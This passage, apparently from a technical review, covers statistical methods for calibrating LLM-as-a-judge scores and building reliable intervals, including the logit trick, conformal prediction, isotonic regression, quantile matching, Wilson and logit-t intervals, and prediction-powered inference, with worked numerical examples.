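where X contains features such as an answer's length. Neither latent score is observable, but the judge's rating probabilities reveal its own. Maia Polo and colleagues call this the logit trick.

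For the judge in the first worked example, whose mean rating was 4.04, the probabilities of a rating of at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.01, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.70, and their log-odds are −4.60, −2.94, −1.39 and 0.85. Each log-odds value equals a cut-point minus the latent score. Fixing the first cut-point at 0 gives a latent score of 4.60 and further cut-points at 1.65, 3.21 and 5.44. All answers must share the same cut-points, so with many answers the method finds the values that most closely reproduce all the probabilities. It then regresses the human ratings on the judge's latent scores with an ordinary ordered logit.

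To avoid infinite log-odds, Bridge adds 0.01 to every rating probability and rescales them before the calculation. This also shrinks the differences between confident judges. On a five-point scale, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 for the top rating have log-odds of 4.6 and 9.2, but 3.0 and 3.2 after the adjustment.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge on six judges, using 20 to 320 human labels. Even without the features X, Bridge predicted human ratings more accurately than the judges' own probabilities did, and its probabilities were better calibrated. A version that ignored the order of the ratings did about as well, so the gain seems to come mainly from recalibrating the judge on human labels. The main limitation they name is that the model may be wrongly specified.

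With the features included, all six judges gave length less weight than human raters did. Katoch and colleagues found that longer answers did better with the judge on MT-Bench. These findings are compatible because a judge can favour long answers, but less strongly than people do.

### When a parametric model is the better choice

Many evaluations mix several kinds of score, and optstop shows how one program can handle them. It stops testing when the posterior range for a system's performance is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking, and it uses a different distribution for each kind of score:

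| Kind of score | Distribution of the observed scores | Latent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | binomial | normal in log-odds |
| Rating | ordered logit | normal, with cut-points |
| Continuous, rescaled to 0–1 | normal for each item's average, with variance μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) / (φᵢnᵢ) | normal in log-odds |

The model for continuous scores is a useful compromise. It keeps an item's latent mean μᵢ between 0 and 1, and gives the average of the item's nᵢ scores normal noise that shrinks as μᵢ approaches 0 or 1. The user has to declare the kind of score, because the program treats all scores as pass/fail by default.

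In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, the program would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the average score by 0.006 on a 0–1 scale. Pilditch didn't run a purely Gaussian version, so the tests don't show how much the tailored distributions contributed.

A parametric model is most useful when each answer has few scores. Three ratings are too few to estimate the shape of an answer's noise distribution, so any estimate has to draw on the scores of other answers, and a model with few parameters can do this with little data. A parametric model is also useful when several judges grade overlapping sets of answers. If five judges each rate ten systems on 80 questions, a many-facet Rasch model describes the 4,000 ratings with about 100 parameters. It also estimates each judge's severity. When different judges grade different systems, a plain average of the ratings can't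 separate severity from answer quality.

Users can check such a model by simulating scores from it and comparing them with the real ones. If the simulated data contain far fewer top ratings, unanimous panels or answers with identical scores than the real data, the model's ranges for individual answers are probably wrong, even if its averages are accurate.

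## How can one judge score be given a reliable range without assuming a distribution?

The ranges in the last section depend on an assumed distribution for the noise, and they can miss the true value too often if that assumption is wrong. Conformal prediction avoids that assumption by setting the range from the judge's past errors on answers that people have also rated. The range is for the rating a human would give, not for the judge's latent score.

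### From past errors to a range

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps for a target coverage of 1 − α:

1. Collect n answers with human ratings, none of which helped to build the judge or any correction of its scores.
2. Compute an error score for each, such as the distance between the judge's score and the human rating.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call it q.
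4. For a new answer with judge score ŷ, report the range from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Suppose that 19 labelled answers give these errors, in order:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.4

For 90% coverage, the position is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so q is 1.6. If the judge gives a new answer a mean rating of 4.04, the range runs from 2.44 to 5.64. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 5, this range contains 3, 4 and 5.

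If nothing sets the new answer apart from the 19 labelled ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list of all their errors. It is therefore no larger than the 18th smallest labelled error with probability 18/20. This argument works for any distribution of errors. Without ties, the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

A 95% range would use the 19th error, 2.4. A 99% range would need a 20th error, which doesn't exist, so the only valid range is the whole scale. A narrower 99% range requires at least 99 labelled answers.

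The error score can be any measure of how badly a candidate fits, not just a distance. A later section covers conformal sets that use r-values as the error score.

### What the guarantee covers

The argument requires the labelled and new answers to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Random draws from one pool of answers meet this condition. The condition fails if a company updates the judge after collecting the labels, if the judge starts grading a different system, or if someone picked the labelled answers because they looked interesting. The experiments below split existing data sets at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable, so they don't test what happens when the condition fails.

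The 90% is also an average over all the labelled samples a user might have drawn. With 19 labels and no ties, the true coverage of the resulting ranges has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points and is below 80% for about one sample in twelve. With 1,000 labels, the standard deviation is about one percentage point.

Finally, the 90% is an average over all kinds of answers. Kumar and colleagues broke down coverage by human rating for one of their image judges, LLaVA-Critic. Its overall coverage before rounding was 90.0%.

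| Human rating | Judge's average error | Coverage before rounding | Coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.67 | 53.0% | 88.9% |
| 2 | +1.13 | 86.9% | 100% |
| 3 | +0.77 | 99.7% | 100% |
| 4 | +0.11 | 98.2% | 100% |
| 5 | −0.80 | 92.4% | 99.2% |

The judge overrates the worst answers, so their ranges are too high and miss almost half the time before rounding. The ranges are least reliable for these answers, which is a problem for anyone using them to catch bad answers.

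Mondrian conformal prediction is a partial remedy that computes a separate q for each group of answers. Kumar and colleagues grouped their 14 tasks into easy, medium and hard. After rounding, the average range for easy tasks shrank from 3.55 to 2.96 points, while the range for hard tasks grew from 3.63 to 3.78 and its coverage rose from 96.7% to 98.2%. A user can also group by human rating, comparing each candidate rating only with the errors of answers that people gave that rating. This keeps the ranges reliable for the worst answers but requires enough labels at every rating.

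### Ties between whole-number errors

When judge and human both give whole numbers, the errors can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Suppose the 19 errors are eight 0s, seven 1s, three 2s and one 3. The 18th smallest is 2, so a judge score of 4 gives the set 2, 3, 4, 5. This set is valid but nearly useless, since it rules out only the lowest rating. Lowering the target to 80% gives the same set, because the 16th smallest error is also 2, so coverage stays at about 90%.

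Gupta and Kumar (2026) found this effect in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. Four judges rated 240 news summaries from the SummEval data set on four criteria, and half of the summaries served as labelled examples. With a target coverage of 80%, the 16 combinations of judge and criterion had an average coverage of 94%. With a target of 90%, the sets contained on average about three of the five ratings for relevance and at least 4.76 for fluency.

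Gupta and Kumar suggest using the size of the set to decide which summaries need a human check. Across all judges and criteria, larger sets went with larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Within single criteria, however, the correlation was only −0.01 to 0.34, because q is the same for every summary scored by a given judge on a given criterion. The size of the set therefore depends only on how close the judge's score is to an end of the scale. If q is 2, a score of 3 always gives five ratings and a score of 5 always gives three, whether or not the summary is hard to grade.

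### Ranges that use the judge's probabilities

A program can produce ranges that adapt to each answer by first learning how human ratings vary with the judge's token probabilities. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine conformal methods, most of which do this. The judges were GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They graded 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, 1,400 dialogue summaries and four sets of about 200 reasoning answers each. Half of each data set served as labelled examples, and the results are averages over 30 random splits.

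Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) predicts a low and a high quantile of the human rating. Its error score is

max(low − y, y − high)

where y is the human rating. If the predicted quantiles are 2.8 and 4.6, a human rating of 5 gives an error of 0.4 and a rating of 4 gives −0.6. The method then moves both ends of every new range outward by q, or inward if q is negative.

R2CCP trains a small neural network to predict a probability for each point on a fine grid of possible human ratings. The range contains the points whose probability exceeds a threshold set using labelled examples.

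Both methods produce endpoints such as 4.6 and 4.9, which a rater may be unable to give. Sheng and colleagues move each endpoint to a permitted rating, a step they call ordinal boundary adjustment. This never reduces coverage, because moving an endpoint inward to the next permitted rating removes only impossible values, and moving it outward widens the range. The SummEval ratings are averages of three raters and come in thirds of a point, so a range from 4.6 to 4.9 becomes 4.67 to 5.

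The table shows results for the DeepSeek judge with a target of 90%. Widths are in points on the 1–5 scale, so the maximum is 4.

| Data | R2CCP width | R2CCP coverage | R2CCP coverage after adjustment | CQR width | CQR coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency | 0.69 | 90.4% | 91.6% | 1.16 | 93.9% |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.89 | 90.1% | 91.8% | 1.31 | 93.0% |
| Summaries: relevance | 2.00 | 89.8% | 93.0% | 2.13 | 91.1% |
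| Summaries: coherence | 2.30 | 90.1% | 93.2% | 2.67 | 92.5% |
| Reasoning: GSM8K | 1.88 | 85.3% | 86.9% | 3.46 | 95.6% |
| Reasoning: CosmosQA | 2.94 | 87.0% | 90.6% | 3.48 | 96.7% |

Rounding the ends of each range raised coverage with almost no change in width, because many human ratings had fallen just outside a range. On Kumar and colleagues' coarser whole-number scale, rounding raised coverage from 90.0% to 98.1% but widened the average range from 3.05 to 3.60 points. The unrounded ranges already met the 90% target, so rounding the ends only inward would have kept that coverage and shortened the ranges.

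Coverage on the reasoning data was often too low, falling to 69% for one method, CHR, with GPT-4o mini. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labelled examples, and coverage did rise as they added more. But the guarantee holds on average for any sample size, so a small sample alone can't explain an average of 69% over 30 splits. One possible cause is fitting the prediction model on the same labels used to measure its errors, which makes the errors look too small.

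Gupta and Kumar's study and the R2CCP study both used GPT-4o mini to grade the fluency of SummEval summaries. Gupta and Kumar got sets that contained nearly all five ratings, while R2CCP gave ranges only 0.92 points wide. The raw scores in the R2CCP study were off by an average of 1.98 points, and much of that error was a consistent bias. If a judge is always exactly two points too low, the simple method needs a q of 2, whereas a method that learns the offset can predict the human rating exactly. Very wide sets around raw scores may therefore reflect a bias that a few labels could remove.

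Sheng and colleagues also tried replacing the judge's score with the midpoint of the R2CCP range. For GPT-4o mini's fluency scores, this reduced the average error from 1.98 to 0.49. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.33, against 0.32 for the probability-weighted mean, so the midpoint mainly corrected the level of the scores, not their order. The midpoint benefits from human labels that the raw score never used, so the comparison doesn't show that the midpoint itself is a good choice. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the test on image tasks, the midpoint reduced the average error only from 1.02 to 0.99 and slightly weakened the correlation.

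### Why a good ranking can come with wide ranges

According to the abstract of the study by Kumar and colleagues, the ranges cover about 40% of the scale for the easiest tasks and 70% for the hardest. Those percentages come from dividing the width by 5, but a scale from 1 to 5 spans 4 points. Divided by 4, the widths for LLaVA-Critic, 2.08 to 3.50 points, are 52% to 88% of the scale.

A higher correlation between judge and human scores often did not come with narrower ranges. Answers about charts had the highest correlation of all 14 tasks, 0.51, but their ranges were 3.08 points wide. A task based on Wikipedia images had a correlation of only 0.16 but narrower ranges, at 2.38 points.

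If a straight line describes the relationship between judge and human scores, knowing the judge's score reduces the standard deviation of the human rating to √(1 − ρ²) of its original size, where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.51 leaves 86% of the spread, and halving the spread takes a correlation of 0.87. The range for a single answer therefore depends heavily on how much human ratings vary. The ranges on the Wikipedia task were probably narrower because human ratings there were more alike, not because the judge was better. Kumar and colleagues' advice to trust absolute scores where ranges are narrow should therefore apply only when those ranges are also clearly narrower than the ones a user would get by ignoring the judge.

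The same judge and method gave ranges of just 0.68 points on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions. The correlation with human ratings was 0.91. Kumar and colleagues credit the clearer task and the use of several raters per caption, though the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The captions may also have been easier to grade. The reported accuracies imply that at least 47% had a human rating of 1, and the judge identified 99.6% of those.

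### Combining several judges

*Robust Conformal Consensus*, by Liu, combines the ranges of several judges into one. It takes a weighted average of their lower ends and another of their upper ends, giving more weight to judges that have tended to agree with the others. Averaging loses the coverage guarantee, so the method measures how far human ratings fall outside the averaged ranges on a separate labelled set, and widens every range at both ends by the conformal quantile of those distances. For example, if three equally weighted judges give 2.5 to 4.5, 3 to 5 and 2 to 4, the averaged range is 2.5 to 4.5. If the quantile is 0.2, the final range is 2.3 to 4.7.

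Liu proves that this second calibration restores the target coverage, but the experiments, which use the same data sets and judges as those of Sheng and colleagues, don't show this. With a target of 90%, the combined ranges built with CHR covered only 71.4% of the human ratings on one reasoning set before rounding. The combined results are also very close to the average of the three single-judge results. For CHR on CosmosQA, the single judges' ranges covered 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7% of the ratings, an average of 74.1%, and the reported consensus figure is 74.0%. A working second calibration should have raised that to about 90%. The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but these results provide no evidence that the consensus is better than a single good judge.

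Kumar and colleagues combined the judges differently, by feeding the rating probabilities of all three into R2CCP. The average range was 3.14 points wide, compared with 2.85 for Gemini alone. They suggest that, with about 2,900 labelled examples, the weaker judges added more noise than information.

### Moving single scores onto the human scale

A judge that is consistently too lenient needs a correction as well as a range. Isotonic regression and quantile matching both learn one from labelled answers without assuming that it has a particular shape, except that a higher judge score must never get a lower corrected score. (Correcting a system's average score is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

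Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function g with the smallest sum of squared errors, Σ(hᵢ − g(jᵢ))², where jᵢ is the judge's score and hᵢ the human rating. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does this by averaging the human ratings at each judge score and merging neighbouring scores whose averages are in the wrong order:

| Judge score | Labelled answers | Average human rating | Corrected score |
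|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 30 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The averages for scores 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with their weighted average, (10 × 2.6 + 30 × 2.2) / 40 = 2.3. The correction can tie answers that had different scores, as it does here, but it can't reverse their order. Ties are more common when the judge's scores are continuous, because the fitted function then has far fewer distinct values than there are scores.

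Quantile matching gives each judge score the human rating at the same position in its own distribution:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of judge scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ finds the lowest human rating that reaches the same share.

| Rating | Judge's scores at or below it | Human ratings at or below it | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | not used |
| 2 | 5% | 30% | 1 |
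| 3 | 20% | 60% | 2 |
| 4 | 70% | 85% | 4 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

On a short scale, the match is only approximate. Here, people gave a rating of 3 most often, but no corrected score is 3.

Quantile matching also ignores which judge score belongs to which human rating. If the judge's scores were random, the corrected scores would still have roughly the right distribution, while isotonic regression would move nearly every score close to the average. Suppose judge scores and human ratings are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. Quantile matching then has a mean squared error of 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, the same as giving every answer the average rating. Regression has an error of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

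In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested a streaming version of quantile matching, which keeps a running count of each rating and updates the correction after every new label. They compared 17 correction methods on five data sets, with GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models as judges. The table gives median results on held-out answers. The uncorrected figures are calculated from the reported improvements. Distribution distance is the average number of points scores would have to move to match the human distribution.

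| Method | Average error | Distribution distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| The same, using rating probabilities | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Neural ODE | 0.55 | 0.35 | 54% |

Quantile matching's clearest advantage is in matching the distribution of scores, which it is designed to do. Its lead in average error is small and may not be real. The figures appear to come from each method's best checkpoint on the held-out answers, which favours streaming methods over isotonic regression, which was fitted only once. Using average absolute error also puts isotonic regression at a disadvantage, because that error is lowest when a method predicts the median human rating, whereas isotonic regression estimates the mean.

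The corrections barely affected ranking, with a median rank correlation with human ratings of 0.494 both before and after. Most of the benefit came from few labels, since stopping after 200 examples typically left a score only 5–6% worse than the best one in the run. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own grading criteria. This suggests fitting a separate correction for each kind of task.

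### A straight line or a flexible curve?

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a simple parametric correction with a flexible one. The linear-Gaussian model assumes that

y given j ~ N(α + βj, σ²)

where y is the reference score and j the judge's score. The neural-ODE method starts at the judge's score and moves it along a path whose speed a small neural network sets at each moment. The end of the path is the corrected score. Paths that start at different scores can't cross, so this method also preserves the order of the answers, but it can bend the scale in ways a straight line can't.

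The reference scores were GPT-4's ratings of 1,700 answers, not human ratings, and Morandi simulated the judge's scores by adding a bias, a curve and random noise to the reference scores. The table shows results on 200 test answers. KL divergence measures the difference between the corrected and reference distributions and is 0 if they are identical.

| Correction | Labels | Average error | Correlation | KL divergence |
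|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Linear-Gaussian | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Linear-Gaussian | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural ODE | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Neural ODE | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

Morandi concludes that the linear model is better with about 100 labels and the neural ODE is better with 1,000 or more. A repeat with 50 random seeds confirmed that the linear model stops improving early. But in that repeat its KL divergence with 100 labels averaged 0.060, so the 0.031 in the table was a lucky result and the linear model's apparent advantage disappears. Morandi ran the neural ODE with only one seed. The neural ODE's advantage with 1,500 labels is plausible but partly a result of the test's design, because the artificial judge contained a curve that no straight line can fit. On the real judges tested by Subasic and colleagues,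 the two approaches had the same median error, 0.55.

The linear-Gaussian model gives a range of about 0.92 points either side of the corrected score, but it assumes normal noise. Its fitted line also ignores the end of the scale. With 1,500 labels, it corrects a judge score of 5 to 1.24 + 0.84 × 5 = 5.44. A conformal range avoids the normal assumption and works with either correction. The user fits the correction on some of the labelled answers, measures its errors on the rest and uses those errors to set the range. With 300 labels, for example, the user could fit the correction on 200 and set a range with 90% coverage from the 91st smallest error on the other 100.

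## Which intervals for an average judge score are reliable?

As a judge grades more answers, the average score over a test becomes more precise and its distribution moves closer to normal, while the range for any single answer stays about as wide. A normal model that fails for single scores can therefore still give a good interval for their average.

### Why averages become normal

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores from one distribution is approximately normal if that distribution has finite variance. Bounded scores always have finite variance, so the theorem covers every rating scale and pass/fail verdict. The theorem doesn't give the number of scores needed, which depends largely on skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a symmetric distribution and negative when the longer tail is toward low scores. Averaging n scores divides the skewness by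 √n.

| Scores | Skewness of one score | Average of 30 | Average of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the first worked example (mean 4.04) | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Verdicts, 80% pass | −1.50 | −0.27 | −0.09 |
| Verdicts, 98% pass | −6.86 | −1.25 | −0.40 |

At a pass rate of 98%, the average of 30 verdicts still has a more lopsided distribution than a single rating in the first row. Also, 55% of such tests contain no failures, so the sample has no variation from which to estimate an error.

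### How the candidate intervals work

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared most of the common intervals on tests with up to 100 items. To see how the intervals differ, suppose a judge scores 20 answers and gives seventeen 5s, two 4s and one 3, so the mean is 4.80 and the standard deviation is 0.52.

| Method | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|
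| Wald | 4.57 to 5.03 |
| t interval | 4.56 to 5.04 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 4.55 to 5.00 |
| Logit-t | 4.36 to 4.94 |
| Normal-inverse-gamma | 4.44 to 4.99 |
| Hoeffding | 3.59 to 5.00 (cut off at 5) |

The Wald interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. The t interval replaces 1.96 with a larger number, 2.09 for 20 scores, because the standard deviation is an estimate. Both intervals are symmetric about the mean, so both extend past the end of the scale here.

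The percentile bootstrap draws 20 scores with replacement from the observed 20, averages them, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. The method assumes no particular distribution, and the interval never extends beyond the scale, but it is too narrow for small samples. With 15 normally distributed scores, it is about 12% narrower than the t interval and covers the true mean only about 92% of the time. The bootstrap also can't draw a score that is missing from the sample. The smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to each resampled score, which widens the interval.

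Logit-t rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and, in its usual form, builds a t interval for the log-odds of their average. If the rescaled average is m and its standard error is s, the standard error in log-odds is s / (m(1 − m)). Converting the ends back gives an interval that stays on the scale and extends further toward the middle of the scale than toward the nearer end. Unlike logit-normal models, this method needs the log-odds of only the average, not of every score, so it works even when some scores are 5.

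The normal-inverse-gamma (NIG) interval is a Bayesian interval that treats the scores as normally distributed with unknown mean and variance. Its prior for the variance is an inverse-gamma distribution, which allows only positive values. In the version that Arawjo recommends, the prior for the mean counts as one extra score in the middle of the scale, which lowers the estimate in the example from 4.80 to 4.71.

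For pass/fail verdicts, the Wilson interval contains every pass rate p that satisfies

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from the candidate rate p, not the observed rate, so the standard error isn't zero when every answer passes. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1, while the Wald interval runs from 1 to 1. For 19 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 0.76 to 0.99 and the Wald interval is 0.85 to 1.05.

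Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the coverage for independent bounded scores of any distribution and any sample size. Its interval is the mean plus or minus

(max − min) √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

with α = 0.05 for 95% coverage. The formula ignores how much the scores actually vary, which makes it very cautious. If ratings on a 1–5 scale have a standard deviation of 0.84, Hoeffding's interval needs about eleven times as many items as Wald's to be equally narrow.

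Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed intervals with the same guarantee that adapt to the variation in the scores. They imagine a gambler who bets against each possible average. To test a pass rate of 0.7, the gambler might start with $1 and multiply it by 1.3 after each pass and by 0.3 after each failure. If the true rate is 0.7, the expected factor is 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1, so the game is fair and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40. After 19 passes and one failure, the gambler has $43.86, so the interval excludes 0.7. A second gambler who bets on low scores sets the upper end, with the same 1-in-40 limit. Arawjo did not test Hoeffding's intervals or the betting ones, so it is unknown how much wider they would be on judge scores than the intervals Arawjo tested.

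### Pass/fail verdicts

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The percentile bootstrap also fell short. Wilson intervals came close to the target at every size, as did Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior. The Bayesian interval runs between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of

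Beta(1 + passes, 1 + failures)

which gives 0.76 to 0.99 for 19 passes out of 20, the same as Wilson.

The Bayesian method had an advantage in this test because the simulated pass rates came from the uniform distribution it uses as its prior, which guarantees that its average coverage is correct. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions of pass rates, the Bayesian method's coverage generally remained at least as good as Wald's.

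All of these intervals assume that the questions are independent. If a test has 20 passages with five questions each, and verdicts on the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, so the 100 questions give about as much information as 45 independent ones. A standard correction estimates this extra variance from the data, but it still gave too little coverage in the small simulated tests. Only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each passage reached the target coverage at every test size. The same problem arises when a judge rates each answer several times and the analysis counts every rating as a new item.

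### What the evalstats simulations found

Arawjo ran a broader comparison to choose the defaults for evalstats, an open-source Python package. It covered 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, 14 distributions of continuous scores between 0 and 1, and 13 distributions of ratings from 1 to 5. Some distributions were deliberately difficult, such as one where 70% of the continuous scores are exactly 0. Arawjo simulated 2,000 tests for each combination of distribution and sample size.

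To test the intervals on real data, Arawjo drew small samples from large benchmarks and counted how often the interval contained the whole benchmark's average. The test has no results for ratings, because large benchmarks with rating-scale scores were hard to find. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for a single average. The worst case is the lowest coverage for any one distribution and sample size.

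| Scores | Method | Average | Worst case | 15 items | 100 items | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Pass/fail | Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Pass/fail | Smooth bootstrap | 84.9% | 16.6% | 72.2% | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| Pass/fail | Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Continuous | t interval | 91.4% | 37.6% | 87.9% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
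| Continuous | Percentile bootstrap | 90.7% | 37.4% | 86.2% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| Continuous | Smooth bootstrap | 92.8% | 37.7% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| Continuous | Logit-t | 95.1% | 90.4% | 95.4% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Ratings | t interval | 94.7% | 92.7% | 94.5% | 95.0% | – |
| Ratings | Percentile bootstrap | 93.5% | 83.4% | 92.1% | 94.6% | – |
| Ratings | Smooth bootstrap | 95.9% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 96.1% | – |
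| Ratings | Logit-t | 95.6% | 93.8% | 96.1% | 95.2% | – |

Intervals for pass/fail verdicts do worst when every verdict in the sample is the same. With a true pass rate of 98% and ten questions, all ten pass 82% of the time. The Wald and bootstrap intervals then contain only the value 1 and miss the true rate, so their coverage is about 18%. Seven of the 12 simulated pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, so the simulation averages describe harder conditions than many real tests. On real pass/fail data, the percentile bootstrap had 85.5% coverage with 15 items and 94.9% with 80.

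The real-data check may overstate every method's coverage at the larger sample sizes. With 100 continuous scores, all methods had coverage above 96%, including those that fell short in the simulations. A sample of 100 is a sizeable part of a benchmark with several hundred items, so its average is probably closer to the benchmark's average than the formulas assume.

Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, with a partial exception for the smooth bootstrap, which reportedly maintains 95% coverage on continuous scores and ratings. However, for single averages of continuous scores, its coverage averaged 92.8% and reached 95% only in the larger samples. On ratings, its coverage rose from 95.3% to 96.1% as the sample grew, probably because the noise it adds shrinks more slowly than the error that the noise offsets.

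Another variant, the BCa bootstrap, adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes a tool for large evaluations, recommends it as more accurate than the percentile version, especially for skewed scores. In the evalstats simulations, BCa raised average coverage only slightly for continuous scores, from 90.7% to 91.8%, and made no difference for ratings.

The methods that did well all use a normal approximation. Wilson applies it to the pass rate, and logit-t to the log-odds of the average. Even the plain t interval, which ignores the scale's limits, beat the percentile bootstrap on ratings. The bootstrap doesn't assume a distribution, but it treats the sample as the whole population, and a sample of 15 scores often lacks the rare low ones. For single averages, Arawjo recommends Wilson for pass/fail verdicts and logit-t for everything else.

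### Intervals for the difference between two systems

When two systems answer the same questions, the usual method subtracts their scores question by question and builds an interval for the average difference. Suppose that on four of 20 questions system A passes and system B fails, and that both get the same verdict on the other 16. The average difference is 0.20, with a Wald interval of 0.02 to 0.38 and a percentile bootstrap interval of 0.05 to 0.40. Both exclude 0, which suggests that A is better. The Bonett–Price interval first adds two imaginary questions, one that only A passes and one that only B passes, and runs from −0.02 to 0.39, which includes 0. This more cautious result is reasonable, because if two equally good systems disagreed on four questions, all four disagreements would favor the same system in one test out of eight.

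The table gives coverage for paired differences in Arawjo's simulations, with 300 simulated tests per combination.

| Scores | Method | Average | Worst case | 15 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 62.9% | 88.6% |
| Pass/fail | BCa bootstrap | 73.0% | 1.0% | 55.1% | 85.6% |
| Pass/fail | Bayesian paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 98.6% | 95.7% |
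| Pass/fail | Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| Continuous | Percentile bootstrap | 93.4% | 82.3% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Continuous | Smooth bootstrap | 95.8% | 87.0% | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| Continuous | Logit-t | 95.0% | 86.7% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Ratings | Percentile bootstrap | 93.2% | 70.3% | 91.3% | 94.6% |
| Ratings | Smooth bootstrap | 95.7% | 70.3% | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Ratings | Logit-t | 95.0% | 89.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
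| Ratings | NIG | 95.2% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian paired method. Bonett–Price has a slightly better worst case and runs about 80 times faster, but it detected fewer real differences (20% against 24%). For ratings, evalstats uses NIG because NIG's intervals were about 6% narrower than logit-t's at nearly the same coverage. NIG is also the most plainly Gaussian of these methods, since it models the individual differences as normal.

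With eight systems there are 28 pairs, so some 95% intervals will probably be wrong. The Šidák correction raises the level of each interval to 0.95^(1/28), or 99.8%, so that all 28 would be right 95% of the time if they were independent. Arawjo tried this with eight prompts for a small model, drawing 20 test cases at a time from a set of 120. At least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed the true difference in about 90% of the draws, compared with 0.6% for Bonett–Price. Because the Bonett–Price intervals were so conservative, 20 cases were enough to rule out the worst prompt only 3% of the time, compared with 97% for 80 cases.

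### Correcting the average for judge bias

An interval can cover the judge's long-run average perfectly and still miss the average that human raters would give. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average with a small random sample of human labels:

PPI estimate = average judge score on n unlabelled items + average of (human − judge) on m labelled items

standard error = √(s_J² / n + s_D² / m)

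Here s_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and s_D that of the differences between human and judge.

Suppose that 300 judge scores have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. On 30 separate labelled items, the human score minus the judge score averages −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The corrected average is 3.9, and its standard error is √(0.64/300 + 0.36/30) = 0.12. The judge scores alone would give 4.2 with a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% interval of 4.11 to 4.29, which excludes the corrected average. Almost all the uncertainty in the corrected average comes from the 30 labels, so even a million judge scores would only reduce its standard error to 0.11.

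Is the judge worth using at all, given that somebody has to label 30 items anyway? If the human ratings also have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 30 labels alone give a standard error of 0.146, and it would take about 45 labels to match PPI. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

average human label + λ × (average judge score on unlabelled items − average judge score on labelled items)

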